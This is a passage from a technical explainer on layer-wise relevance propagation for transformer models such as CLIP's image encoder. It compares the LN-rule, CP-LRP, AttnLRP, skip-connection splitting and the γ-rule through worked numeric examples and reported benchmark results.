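The LN-rule covers the centering and the division but not the learned scale and offset, while the identity rule covers only the division. Achtibat and colleagues use the ε-rule for the centering, scale and offset, so they describe Ali and colleagues' treatment of the division as an identity rule too. For centering and division together, the two methods give the same relevances when the ε-rule's stabilizer is zero. They differ if someone applies the identity rule to the entire layer, which the wording of AttnLRP's proposition, taken alone, would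 allow.

### Three features under both rules

Suppose a token has the features 6, 2 and 1. Their mean is 3, their deviations are 3, −1 and −2, and their standard deviation is √(14/3) ≈ 2.16. This example sets ε to zero and omits the scale and offset. Suppose also that the rest of the network is linear and the three normalized values contribute 6, 1 and −4 to a score of 3.

Under AttnLRP, the identity rule first passes relevances of 6, 1 and −4 to the three deviations. The centering step then splits each relevance among the original features. The first deviation is 6 × ⅔ − 2 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅓ = 4 − 0.67 − 0.33 = 3, so its relevance of 6 splits into 8, −1.33 and −0.67. The relevance of 1 at the second deviation splits into 2, −1.33 and 0.33, and the −4 at the third splits into −4, −1.33 and 1.33. Adding the shares for each feature gives 6, −4 and 1. The LN-rule combines both steps and gives the same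 result.

| Feature | Value | Relevance arriving | Gradient times input | LN-rule, or AttnLRP with centering | Identity rule for the entire layer | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 6 | 2.14 | 6 | 6 | 10.94 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | −3.57 | −4 | 1 | −2.76 |
| x₃ | 1 | −4 | 1.43 | 1 | −4 | 1.27 |
| Sum | | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | |

Skipping the centering gives x₂ and x₃ the wrong signs but conserves the token's total relevance, so the error isn't visible at this layer. It can appear further back, because each feature's relevance determines how much goes to the skip connection, to the branch and, through attention, to other patches.

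Skipping the centering can also make the relevance scores numerically unstable. A feature with value 0 in a token with mean 3 has a deviation of −3 and can receive relevance. The ε-rule in the layer below then divides that relevance by 0 plus a tiny stabilizer. Achtibat and colleagues explain that the division step alone is safe, because a centered feature of zero produces an output of zero, which receives no relevance. They report the same instability in an earlier approach by Elena Voita and colleagues, which keeps the expansion at the actual input and spreads the absorbed relevance evenly over the features.

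The learned scale does not change the shares, since it multiplies a single value. The offset absorbs relevance, like any other bias. If the scaled value of the first feature is 1.5 and its offset is 0.5, the layer's output for that feature is 2. If that output has a relevance of 8, the normalized value receives 6 and the offset absorbs 2. Applying the identity rule to the entire layer would pass on all 8, which conserves more relevance but attributes the effect of a constant to the image.

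### Detaching the denominator

Neither rule needs code that computes relevances layer by layer. Deep-learning libraries have a function, called detach in PyTorch, that returns a number unchanged but makes the gradient computation treat it as a constant. Ali and colleagues apply it to the denominator:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − m) / detach(√(ε + Var)).

The user writes the layer this way, runs the model as usual and computes gradient times input. The model's output stays the same, because detaching affects only the backward pass. The mean must stay attached, or the centering would drop out of the gradient.

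In the three-feature example, the ordinary gradient with respect to the features is (0.36, −1.79, 1.43). With the denominator detached, the gradient is (1, −2, 1), and multiplying it by the feature values 6, 2 and 1 gives the LN-rule's relevances of 6, −4 and 1. Arras and colleagues prove this equivalence for PyTorch's layer normalization, including its scale and offset. The layer is linear once the denominator is constant, so gradient times input and the ε-rule give the same relevances.

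Detaching also saves time, because the gradient has fewer terms. On movie reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation with both the attention weights and the denominators detached, compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient times input. Arras and colleagues extended the technique to AttnLRP, and on the text model BERT-base their version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software, which computes relevances explicitly.

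### Summed relevance against the model's output

Ali and colleagues checked conservation in two models by comparing each model's output score with the sum of the relevances over its input embeddings. One was a transformer that classifies movie reviews from SST-2 as positive or negative. The other was a two-layer Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST after each image has been cut into small regions.

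With the denominators and the attention weights held constant, the relevance sums followed the output scores closely on both models. Gradient times input did much worse, and on the digits its sums were almost anticorrelated with the scores, tending to fall as the output rose. On the movie reviews, GAE and two methods that combine attention weights across layers did not conserve the score either.

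Ali and colleagues attribute the small gaps that remained under the LRP rules to biases in the linear layers. The activation functions in the feed-forward layers may have contributed too, since Arras and colleagues note that this early implementation had no LRP rule for them. The check changed attention and normalization together, so it doesn't measure how much each contributes to conservation. Neither model was a CLIP encoder.

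### Influence through the denominator

Treating the denominator as constant ignores the fact that a feature far from the mean raises the standard deviation and so shrinks every other normalized value in its token. The last column of the table includes this effect. Setting x₁ to zero reduces the standard deviation from 2.16 to 0.82, so the remaining deviations count 2.6 times as much. The score falls from 3 to −7.94, which makes the true effect of removing x₁ 10.94, while the LN-rule assigns x₁ a relevance of 6.

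Gradient times input accounts for changes in the denominator, but only when the input changes very slightly. It gives x₁ a value of 2.14, which is further from 10.94 than the LN-rule's value, but it is more accurate than the LN-rule for x₂ and x₃. In a token with 768 features, a typical feature contributes so little to the variance that removing it changes the standard deviation by less than 0.1%. This doesn't show that removing a patch has a similarly small effect, because that changes all the features of its token at once.

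Defenders of the rule can answer that it was meant only to divide the score, not to predict such changes. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) makes the same distinction between relevance propagation and gradients. Arras and colleagues call the constant standard deviation a simplifying assumption, and point out that gradients avoid it only by explaining the score's derivatives instead of the score. The defenders' answer is sound as an account of what the relevance values mean, but the faithfulness of the resulting map still has to be tested by changing the input.

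Ali and colleagues ran such a test on seven text datasets, one dataset of molecules and the MNIST digits. They started from an empty input, added the original input's parts with the most relevant first, and recorded the probability of the correct class. A larger area under the resulting curve means a better ordering.

| Parts held constant | SST-2 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient times input) | 0.847 | 0.942 |
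| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.942 |
| Normalization denominators | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.948 |

Holding only the denominators constant worked better than holding only the attention weights constant on all nine datasets, and holding both constant added at most 0.015 to the area. The test reruns the model at every step, so the variances change as parts are added. Treating the variances as constant still gave a better order than using the gradient, which includes those changes.

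Arras and colleagues test the methods on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, so the subject should be the most relevant word. On GPT-2-small, a language model that normalizes before attention as CLIP does, one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject in 74% of sentences under LRP and in 26% under gradient times input, which is about the same as chance. These two methods differ in more than their normalization rule. On BERT-base, the size of the plain gradient, not multiplied by the input, scored 78%, the same as AttnLRP and above LRP's 69%. The plain gradient includes the denominator's effect, so that effect alone doesn't prevent a good ranking.

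## Attention: holding the weights constant or propagating through the softmax

An attention head multiplies its attention weights by its values, and both depend on the image, so relevance at the head's output can travel back by two routes. One goes through the values to the tokens the head attended to. The other goes through the weights and the softmax to the queries and keys, which determine how much the head attends to each token. Ali and colleagues' CP-LRP (conservative propagation LRP) uses only the route through the values, while AttnLRP uses both.

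We can compare the two methods on a small attention head in which the CLS token attends only to two patches. Its scaled matching scores, the softmax logits, are 1.386 for patch 1 and 0 for patch 2. Their exponentials are 4 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Each value vector has one entry, which is 1 for patch 1 and 3 for patch 2. The head's output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. This output is also the score being explained, so its relevance is 1.4.

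### Why gradient times input breaks conservation

Proposition 3.1 of Ali and colleagues says what happens to the total relevance in such a head when gradient times input serves as the relevance rule:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(ℓ, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ.

The tokens xᵢ supply the keys and values, the tokens x′ⱼ supply the queries, and yⱼ is the output for query j. In CLIP's image encoder, the same tokens serve both roles. Covⱼ(ℓ, x) is the covariance between the logits ℓ and the tokens, with query j's attention weights as the probabilities. The formula omits the value map, which Ali and colleagues treat as a separate linear layer, so the example uses the values 1 and 3 in place of x.

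The weighted mean of the logits is 0.8 × 1.386 ≈ 1.109, and the weighted mean of the values is 1.4. The weighted mean of their product is also 1.109, because patch 2 has a logit of 0 and patch 1 has a value of 1. The covariance is therefore 1.109 − 1.109 × 1.4 ≈ −0.444. Gradient times input gives the inputs a total of 1.4 − 2 × 0.444 ≈ 0.51, instead of 1.4.

The factor of 2 comes from the way queries and keys combine. The sum of gradient times input is the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow by the same small percentage. If they grow by 1%, the values grow by 1%, which accounts for the term Σⱼ R(yⱼ). But each logit is a product of a query and a key, so it grows by about 2%, and the resulting change in the weights adds the covariance twice. (The derivation leaves out biases in the query and key maps.)

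If the tokens with the larger logits also have the values that raise the score, the covariance term is positive and gradient times input gives the head too much relevance. In the example, patch 1 has the larger logit and the smaller value, so the head gets too little relevance. Ali and colleagues conclude that an explanation can over- or underrepresent particular heads. In layer normalization, by contrast, gradient times input always loses nearly all of the relevance.

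The proposition assumes that the weighted means of the logits and of the tokens are both zero. Ali and colleagues say this mainly keeps the equation simple, and their appendix gives a longer version without the assumption. The two extra terms in that version each equal the covariance whatever the means are, so the short equation holds in general, including in the example, where neither mean is zero.

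### CP-LRP: all relevance goes to the values

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The head is then a linear layer from values to output, and the ε-rule with its stabilizer at zero gives

R(Vᵢ) = [ AᵢVᵢ / Σₖ AₖVₖ ] · R(O),

where O is the output and the rule applies to each entry of the value vector separately. A patch that several tokens attend to adds up the shares it receives from all of them. Patch 1 contributed 0.8 to the output of 1.4 and patch 2 contributed 0.6, so these are their relevances. The queries and keys receive nothing. In code, the user detaches the weights, as with the denominator in layer normalization. The idea is older than CP-LRP: researchers had already handled the multiplicative gates of LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, in this way.

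The numbers 0.8 and 0.6 are also leave-one-out effects if removing a patch means setting its value to zero and leaving the weights at 0.8 and 0.2. Removing patch 1 this way lowers the output by 0.8. If patch 1 is instead removed from the attention altogether, the softmax gives patch 2 all the weight and the output rises from 1.4 to 3. The effect of patch 1 is then −1.6, and the effect of removing patch 2 in the same way is 0.4. CP-LRP leaves out this shift of attention between patches.

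The activation tests in the previous section showed only small gains from holding the attention weights constant. Ali and colleagues also ran a pruning test on the same nine datasets. They removed the parts of the input with the smallest absolute relevance first and measured the squared change in the model's output, which should stay small if those parts matter little. Holding only the weights constant did better than gradient times input on six datasets and slightly worse on three. When the normalization denominators were already held constant, holding the weights constant too reduced the squared change on all nine datasets, for example from 1.78 to 1.56 on the SST-2 movie reviews.

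### AttnLRP: an equal split between weights and values

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP leaves the queries and keys out of the explanation. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors, so each of N factors receives 1/N. Applying the ε-rule to both factors of a two-factor product would give each one the product's full relevance and double the total.

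Shapley values are one way to justify the equal split. This method from game theory averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. Here the factors start at zero and take their actual values one at a time. The product stays at zero until the last factor is set, so that factor gets all the credit. With two factors, each comes last in half of the orders and so receives half of the product on average. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from a Taylor expansion.

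For attention, they first divide the output's relevance among the products AᵢVᵢ with the ε-rule and then halve each share. For a head with several querying tokens j and value entries p, the weights receive

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ [ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) ] · R(Oⱼₚ).

The formula for the values has the same fraction but sums over the querying tokens j instead of the value entries p. In the example, the values of patches 1 and 2 receive 0.4 and 0.3, and their weights receive the same amounts. This step conserves relevance, since the values and the weights receive 0.7 each.

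### The softmax rule and the relevance it absorbs

The 0.7 at the weights must now pass through the softmax to the logits. Achtibat and colleagues approximate the softmax by its tangent at the actual logits. Raising a logit increases its own weight and lowers all the others: the slope of Aᵢ with respect to its own logit is Aᵢ(1 − Aᵢ), and the slope of another weight Aⱼ is −AⱼAᵢ. They multiply each slope by the logit ℓᵢ and by the ratio R(Aⱼ)/Aⱼ, as in the ε-rule, and add up the results:

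R(ℓᵢ) = ℓᵢ · ( R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ Σⱼ R(Aⱼ) ).

For patch 1 this gives 1.386 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ −0.22. The result is negative because a larger logit for patch 1 would move attention away from patch 2, which has the larger value. Patch 2 receives 0 because its logit is 0. Each logit is a product of a query and a key, so the product rule halves the logit's relevance again.

The table follows the relevance through the head to the values, keys and query. In the last column, both logits are larger by 1.

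| Recipient | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | AttnLRP, logits 2.386 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of patch 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Value of patch 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Key of patch 1 | −0.44 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Key of patch 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Query of the CLS token | −0.44 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Sum | 0.51 | 1.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Missing from 1.40 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

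AttnLRP doesn't conserve relevance at the softmax. Of the 0.7 that reached the weights, −0.22 went on to the logits, and the remaining 0.92 was absorbed by a bias term, which is what the tangent approximation leaves over. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax should have a bias term because N logits of zero still produce weights of 1/N, which can't be attributed to any logit. But the term also includes the approximation error, so for the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the leftover parts are about 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 0.5 each. The amount absorbed therefore varies with the image, whereas a learned bias is fixed.

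*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally. That is true of the two products, weights times values and queries times keys. For the softmax, it depends on whether the bias term counts as a recipient of relevance. Achtibat and colleagues count it as one, as they do with learned biases, so they regard the relevance it absorbs as preserved. Counted this way, the relevance in the example adds up to 0.7 − 0.22 + 0.92 = 1.4, as it should. But a heatmap shows only the relevance that reaches the inputs, which sums to 0.48. Setting all of a model's learned biases to zero doesn't close this gap, because this bias term comes from the softmax. The check that the input relevances sum to the score therefore works for CP-LRP but not for AttnLRP.

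AttnLRP can lose much of the relevance even when the attention weights have no influence on the output. If both patches had the value 2, the output would be 2 for any choice of weights. CP-LRP would assign 1.6 to patch 1 and 0.4 to patch 2. AttnLRP would assign them 0.8 and 0.2, because it would still send half of the relevance to the weights, and the softmax rule would pass none of that half on.

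In AttnLRP, relevance halves each time it passes through the values in an attention layer, so after three such layers it keeps an eighth of its size. Unless the relevance returned through queries and keys makes up the difference, AttnLRP therefore gives less weight to information that took more attention steps to reach the CLS token. This changes the map's pattern, whereas halving every part of the map would change only its scale.

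### Adding a constant to the logits

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output. If we add 1 to both logits, they become 2.386 and 1, but the weights are still 0.8 and 0.2 and the head has the same output. Under Achtibat and colleagues' rule, however, patch 1's logit receives 2.386 × (−0.16) ≈ −0.38 and patch 2's receives 1 × 0.16 = 0.16. The total is still −0.22, because the terms in brackets always sum to zero, but it is divided differently between the patches. Adding 10 instead of 1 would give −1.82 and 1.60.

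Whether this affects the heatmap depends on where the constant comes from. A bias in the key map adds the same amount to all of a query's logits. When the ε-rule passes relevance back through the key map, it assigns the extra relevance to that bias, so the patches' relevance doesn't change. If the constant instead comes from a feature all the patches share, such as the photograph's overall colour, the patches keep the extra relevance. In the last column of the table, patch 1's total falls from 0.29 to 0.21 and patch 2's rises from 0.30 to 0.38, although the effects of removing them from the attention stay at −1.6 and 0.4 respectively.

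### Why the bias term is hard to avoid

Earlier LRP versions for transformers enforced conservation at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues explain that this can make the map useless because it can cause the same division by almost zero as layer normalization. One way to enforce conservation is the identity rule, which would give patch 2's logit of 0 its weight's relevance of 0.3. If this logit is the sum of two query-key products, 1 and −1, the ε-rule with a stabilizer of 0.000001 then gives them relevances of 300,000 and −300,000. Another way, spreading the bias term's relevance evenly over the logits, causes the same problem.

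Achtibat and colleagues tried these options on a language model that answered a question about a text on Mount Everest. The relevances ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With CP-LRP and AttnLRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

A third option is to leave out the bias term and divide by the sum of the linear contributions alone, but this can reverse signs. In the example, patch 1's logit lowers the weight of patch 2, with a linear contribution of −0.22. Patch 2's own logit contributes nothing, so the sum is also −0.22. Their ratio is 1, so patch 1's logit receives all of the relevance of 0.3, which is positive even though the logit lowers the weight.

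For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues suggest a variant of the softmax rule that counts only positive contributions, including the positive part of the bias term. They say it can make the maps more faithful, although it takes longer to compute. In the example, patch 1's logit contributes 0.22 to its own weight of 0.8 and the bias term contributes the other 0.58, so the logit receives a relevance of 0.22/0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 0.11. Its relevance was −0.22 under the original rule, and it becomes positive because the variant ignores how patch 1's logit lowers patch 2's weight.

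### The case for including queries and keys

CP-LRP assigns relevance to the values a head combines, but not to the queries and keys that set the attention weights. In the example, the output could lie anywhere between 1 and 3, depending on the weights, which the logits determine. A patch can influence the score through these weights even if its value contributes little. For example, a patch showing a collar might supply a query that picks out the dog's head in an early block. CP-LRP would give the collar no relevance for this. It also can't explain individual neurons in the query and key layers, which Achtibat and colleagues want to study.

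The AttnLRP paper compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP on a question about how high a 1922 Mount Everest expedition climbed, using each method to explain the model's choice of a digit in the answer. AttnLRP assigns the highest relevance to the correct token in the text. CP-LRP assigns much of the relevance to the marker at the start of the text and also highlights unrelated words such as "attracts".

The AttnLRP paper also compares AttnLRP and CP-LRP on several language models. The test on Llama 2-7b removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means a more faithful ranking. AttnLRP scored 2.50 on movie reviews and 10.93 on predicting the next word in Wikipedia, while CP-LRP scored 1.72 and 7.85. For question answering, the test was whether the most relevant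 token belonged to the correct answer.

| Model and task | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7b, movie reviews (area) | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2-7b, Wikipedia (area) | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions (accuracy) | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The gap is largest on Mixtral, which also uses a softmax outside attention to choose which of several "expert" feed-forward layers process a token. Achtibat and colleagues attribute AttnLRP's larger advantage on this model to these extra nonlinear parts. The gap is 0.03 on Flan-T5-XL, which they describe as having only standard attention layers, making it more like CLIP in this respect. They also found little difference on ImageNet vision transformers once both methods used the γ-rule in the linear layers.

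### The order of multiplication

You et al. criticize the equal split itself, showing that it violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Their example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the rule gives 12 to the factor 4 and 12 to the product 2 × 3, which it then splits into 6 for each factor. If the network computes 2 × (3 × 4), the factor 2 gets 12, and 3 and 4 get 6 each.

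| Factor | (2 × 3) × 4 | 2 × (3 × 4) | One product of three factors | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| Sum | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Setting any factor to zero reduces the product by 24, so leave-one-out gives all three the same score. AttnLRP's rule for N factors also gives them equal shares, 8 each, if it handles the multiplication as one step. The unequal shares come from applying the rule twice in sequence. You et al. suggest a remedy along these lines, merging larger parts of the attention block before propagating relevance, but they leave developing it to future work.

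The same choice of order arises in linear attention, a variant without a softmax. Its output is the matrix product QKᵀV, which can be computed with either QKᵀ or KᵀV first. Computing QKᵀ first gives the values half of the relevance and the queries and keys a quarter each, whereas computing KᵀV first gives the queries half.

You et al. tested this on a one-layer network that classifies MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. They built two versions with identical weights that differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's maps for the two versions had an average correlation of 0.79. Leave-one-out gave identical maps for both versions, as did integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

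AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was close to zero for both versions (0.07 and −0.07), so choosing the better order would not have fixed the maps. Invariance does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out either, since integrated gradients is invariant and its correlation was −0.37.

In CLIP, the softmax lies between the two products, so computing KᵀV first would change the model. You et al. therefore say only that standard attention may also violate the requirement. The experiment does show that the values receive half the relevance because of how the computation is arranged, not because of how much they matter. CP-LRP avoids the problem in CLIP's attention because it holds the weights constant, so the remaining steps are linear and no relevance has to be divided between factors.

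### Agreement with leave-one-out on movie reviews

You and colleagues then compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on twelve-layer BERT-base models fine-tuned to classify movie reviews from the SST and IMDB datasets. They removed one token at a time by masking it in the attention, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and computed the correlation between these changes and each method's relevances. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two results.

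| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network. CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two are almost equal on IMDB. You et al. suggest that the longer IMDB reviews contain more correlated words. On the cumulative test, AttnLRP does slightly better on SST and CP-LRP does slightly better on IMDB.

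A method can agree closely with leave-one-out and still rank tokens poorly for removing many at once. On IMDB, leave-one-out's own ranking has a gap of 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. If a review says "wonderful" and "superb", removing either word alone may change little, so leave-one-out gives each word a low value even if removing both would change the result. The IMDB comparison is also not fully matched, because the cumulative test removed blocks of 16 tokens.

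You and colleagues normalized each map by dividing it by its sum before computing the correlation, which may be another source of error. Dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of every relevance, and because of absorption, AttnLRP's sum can be negative even when the score is positive. Some maps in the average may therefore have had their signs reversed.

To find which layers cause the difference between the methods, You et al. started from AttnLRP and switched selected layers to CP-LRP's treatment of attention. The correlations with leave-one-out changed as follows.

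| Layers using CP-LRP's rule | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that propagating through the softmax does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this. Changing layers 7 to 12 gave a higher correlation than changing all twelve, and changing layer 10 alone raised the correlation to 0.32, the largest effect of any single layer. On IMDB, however, changing the last two layers lowered the correlation, and the best result came from keeping AttnLRP's rule in the last few layers. The IMDB differences are all small.

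You et al. offer two explanations for the harm. One is that a softmax produces uniform attention even when the logits carry no information, so LRP spreads relevance evenly over irrelevant tokens. This doesn't fit AttnLRP's softmax rule when the logits are zero, because the rule multiplies by the logit and so gives zero relevance. The explanation could apply only to the half of the relevance that goes through the values, and CP-LRP sends even more through them.

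Their other explanation is more plausible. When the logits are large but similar, the tangent at the actual logits poorly approximates the effect of removing a token. The rule also multiplies by the logits themselves, which can produce large relevances of opposite sign, as in the example with 10 added to both logits.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the equal split, because CP-LRP changes both. You et al. acknowledge this when they introduce the comparison, but later attribute the difference to the softmax. A version that halved the relevance at the values but passed nothing through the softmax would separate the two effects.

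These BERT results concern text. You et al. masked whole words, whereas image tests usually replace patches with grey or blurred ones, which still take part in the attention. A photograph given to CLIP also has many neighbouring patches with nearly the same content, so removing one may have little effect. For standard vision transformers, Achtibat et al. themselves recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, when speed matters. They say this also reduces the noise that the softmax introduces into the backward pass.

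## Skip connections, feed-forward layers and patch embeddings

On its way back through CLIP's Base-size image encoder, relevance meets 24 additions, one for each attention or feed-forward branch that rejoins its skip connection. An addition is a linear layer whose weights are all 1, so the ε-rule covers it. The rule treats each of a token's 768 features separately. If a feature with relevance R is the sum of a value a from the skip connection and a value b from the branch, then with ε = 0

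R(a) = a / (a + b) · R, R(b) = b / (a + b) · R.

Suppose the skip connection contributes 3 and the branch 1 to a feature with relevance 2. The skip connection then receives relevance 1.5 and the branch 0.5. If they contribute 1 and 4 to another feature of the same token, with relevance 5, they receive 1 and 4. Across the two features, the skip connection receives 2.5 and the branch 4.5.

### When the two summands nearly cancel

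A branch can also cancel part of the token's existing value. If the token's value is 2 and the branch adds −1.9, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 20 and −19. A stabilizer of 0.1 reduces these shares to 10 and −9.5 but loses half of the relevance. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), which extends LRP to many kinds of vision transformer, uses a stabilizer of 10⁻⁶, which prevents division by zero but leaves the larger share at 19.9998.

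In the feed-forward layer the harm is limited, because the branch returns its −19 to the same token, where it offsets the 20. But if biases absorb a tenth of the −19, the token ends up with 2.9 instead of 1. The attention branch spreads its −19 over other tokens as well, so a feature with a relevance of 1 can give one patch a large positive relevance and its neighbours large negative ones.

How often this happens depends on how much relevance reaches such a feature. If all later steps use the ε-rule, with attention weights and denominators held constant, a feature's relevance is its value times a derivative. A feature with a value of 0.1 and a relevance of 1 therefore has a derivative of 10. If the derivative were 0.5, its relevance would be 0.05, which splits into 1 and −0.95. The addition itself amplifies nothing because it passes the derivative on unchanged, so Nishankar and colleagues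 can handle the addition with the ordinary gradient computation. The risk is greater with rules that can give a near-zero feature a large relevance, such as the identity rule applied to an entire layer normalization.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) proposes other ways to split relevance. ResNets are convolutional image classifiers with skip connections, some of which resize the features they carry. Otsuki and colleagues accept that the original LRP can handle plain skip connections, the only kind in CLIP's vision transformer, but say it can't handle those that resize features. One of their rules gives each summand half of the relevance, and another divides it in proportion to the summands' absolute values. They also consider sending all the relevance through the branch when the skip connection is plain.

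| Rule | Skip connection (value 2) | Branch (value −1.9) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (ε = 0) | 20 | −19 | 1 |
| Proportional, ε = 0.1 | 10 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Absolute values | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Everything through the branch | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last three rules conserve relevance and can't produce large values, but they ignore signs, so the branch that lowered the feature by 1.9 still receives positive relevance. Splitting relevance into equal halves also ignores how much each summand contributed. Over 24 additions, it would shrink the relevance that travels only along skip connections to less than a ten-millionth of its original value.

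Otsuki and colleagues chose the absolute-value rule after preliminary experiments with ResNet-50. They rounded the values in their raw maps to a few levels because the maps concentrated too strongly on irrelevant regions. As a result, the final map no longer sums exactly to the score. For transformers, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) normalizes the relevances at skip connections to keep their total constant.

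### The feed-forward layer and its biases

GELU, the activation function between the feed-forward layer's two linear maps, acts on each neuron separately. Achtibat and colleagues therefore apply the identity rule, which passes the neuron's relevance on unchanged. GELU is defined as GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The identity rule is equivalent to holding Φ(z) constant, so software can again compute gradient times input, this time with Φ(z) detached.

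The ordinary gradient would give a different result. At z = −1, GELU outputs about −0.16 and has a slope of about −0.08. If the output has a relevance of 1, gradient times input gives the neuron −0.53, while the identity rule gives it 1. The signs differ because GELU falls slightly before it rises, so a small increase in z at this point makes the output more negative.

The ε-rule then divides the neuron's relevance among its inputs and its bias. Biases can raise or lower the total relevance on a map. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 1, input contributions of 3 and −0.5, and a bias of −0.5, its inputs receive 1.5 and −0.25. These sum to 1.25, which is 0.25 more than the neuron's relevance.

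Nishankar and colleagues found that their maps kept 0.82 of the score's relevance with CP-LRP's rule for attention, and 0.29 when they propagated relevance through the softmax as AttnLRP does. The other rules in the CP-LRP version conserve relevance except for what constants and stabilizers absorb, so biases and other constants presumably account for most of the missing 0.18.

### Why maps of deep vision transformers are noisy

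Even a pass that conserves relevance well can produce a speckled map. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to gradient shattering, in which the gradient of a deep network can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs and so resemble noise. The ε-rule has the same problem because it is equivalent to gradient times input when the nonlinear factors are constant. They saw this noise in vision transformers but not in language models.

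Dividing relevance in proportion to contributions can make the noise grow. If a neuron's positive contributions add up to 3 and its negative ones to −2, a relevance of 1 is split into 3 and −2, which is 5 in absolute terms. After three such layers, the positive relevances could total 63 and the negative ones −62 if none met at the same neuron and cancelled, though their sum would still be 1. A patch's relevance is then a small difference between large numbers, so a slight change in the image can alter it considerably.

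Gibaru and Nyiri measured this sensitivity on VGG-16, a convolutional classifier. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the proportional rule's map by 1.5% and the other LRP rules' maps by only 0.06% to 0.11%.

### The γ-rule

The γ-rule reduces the noise by giving positive contributions extra weight before dividing the relevance. For a linear layer, Nishankar and colleagues write it as

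Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / (Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) + ε) ] · Rⱼ,

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and γ is zero or greater. With γ = 0, this is the ε-rule. With γ = 0.25, the contributions 3 and −2 count as 3.75 and −2, which sum to 1.75. A relevance of 1 then splits into 3.75/1.75 ≈ 2.14 and −2/1.75 ≈ −1.14.

| γ | Share of the contribution 3 | Share of the contribution −2 | Sum of absolute shares |
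|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 4.99 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 | 3.29 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 130 | 1.01 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| No upper limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With γ = 0.25, three such layers would multiply the absolute relevance by at most 35 instead of 125. As γ grows without limit, the γ-rule approaches the z⁺-rule, which gives relevance only to positive contributions. On ImageNet, switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised Achtibat and colleagues' faithfulness score from 2.53 to 6.06.

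### Activations of both signs

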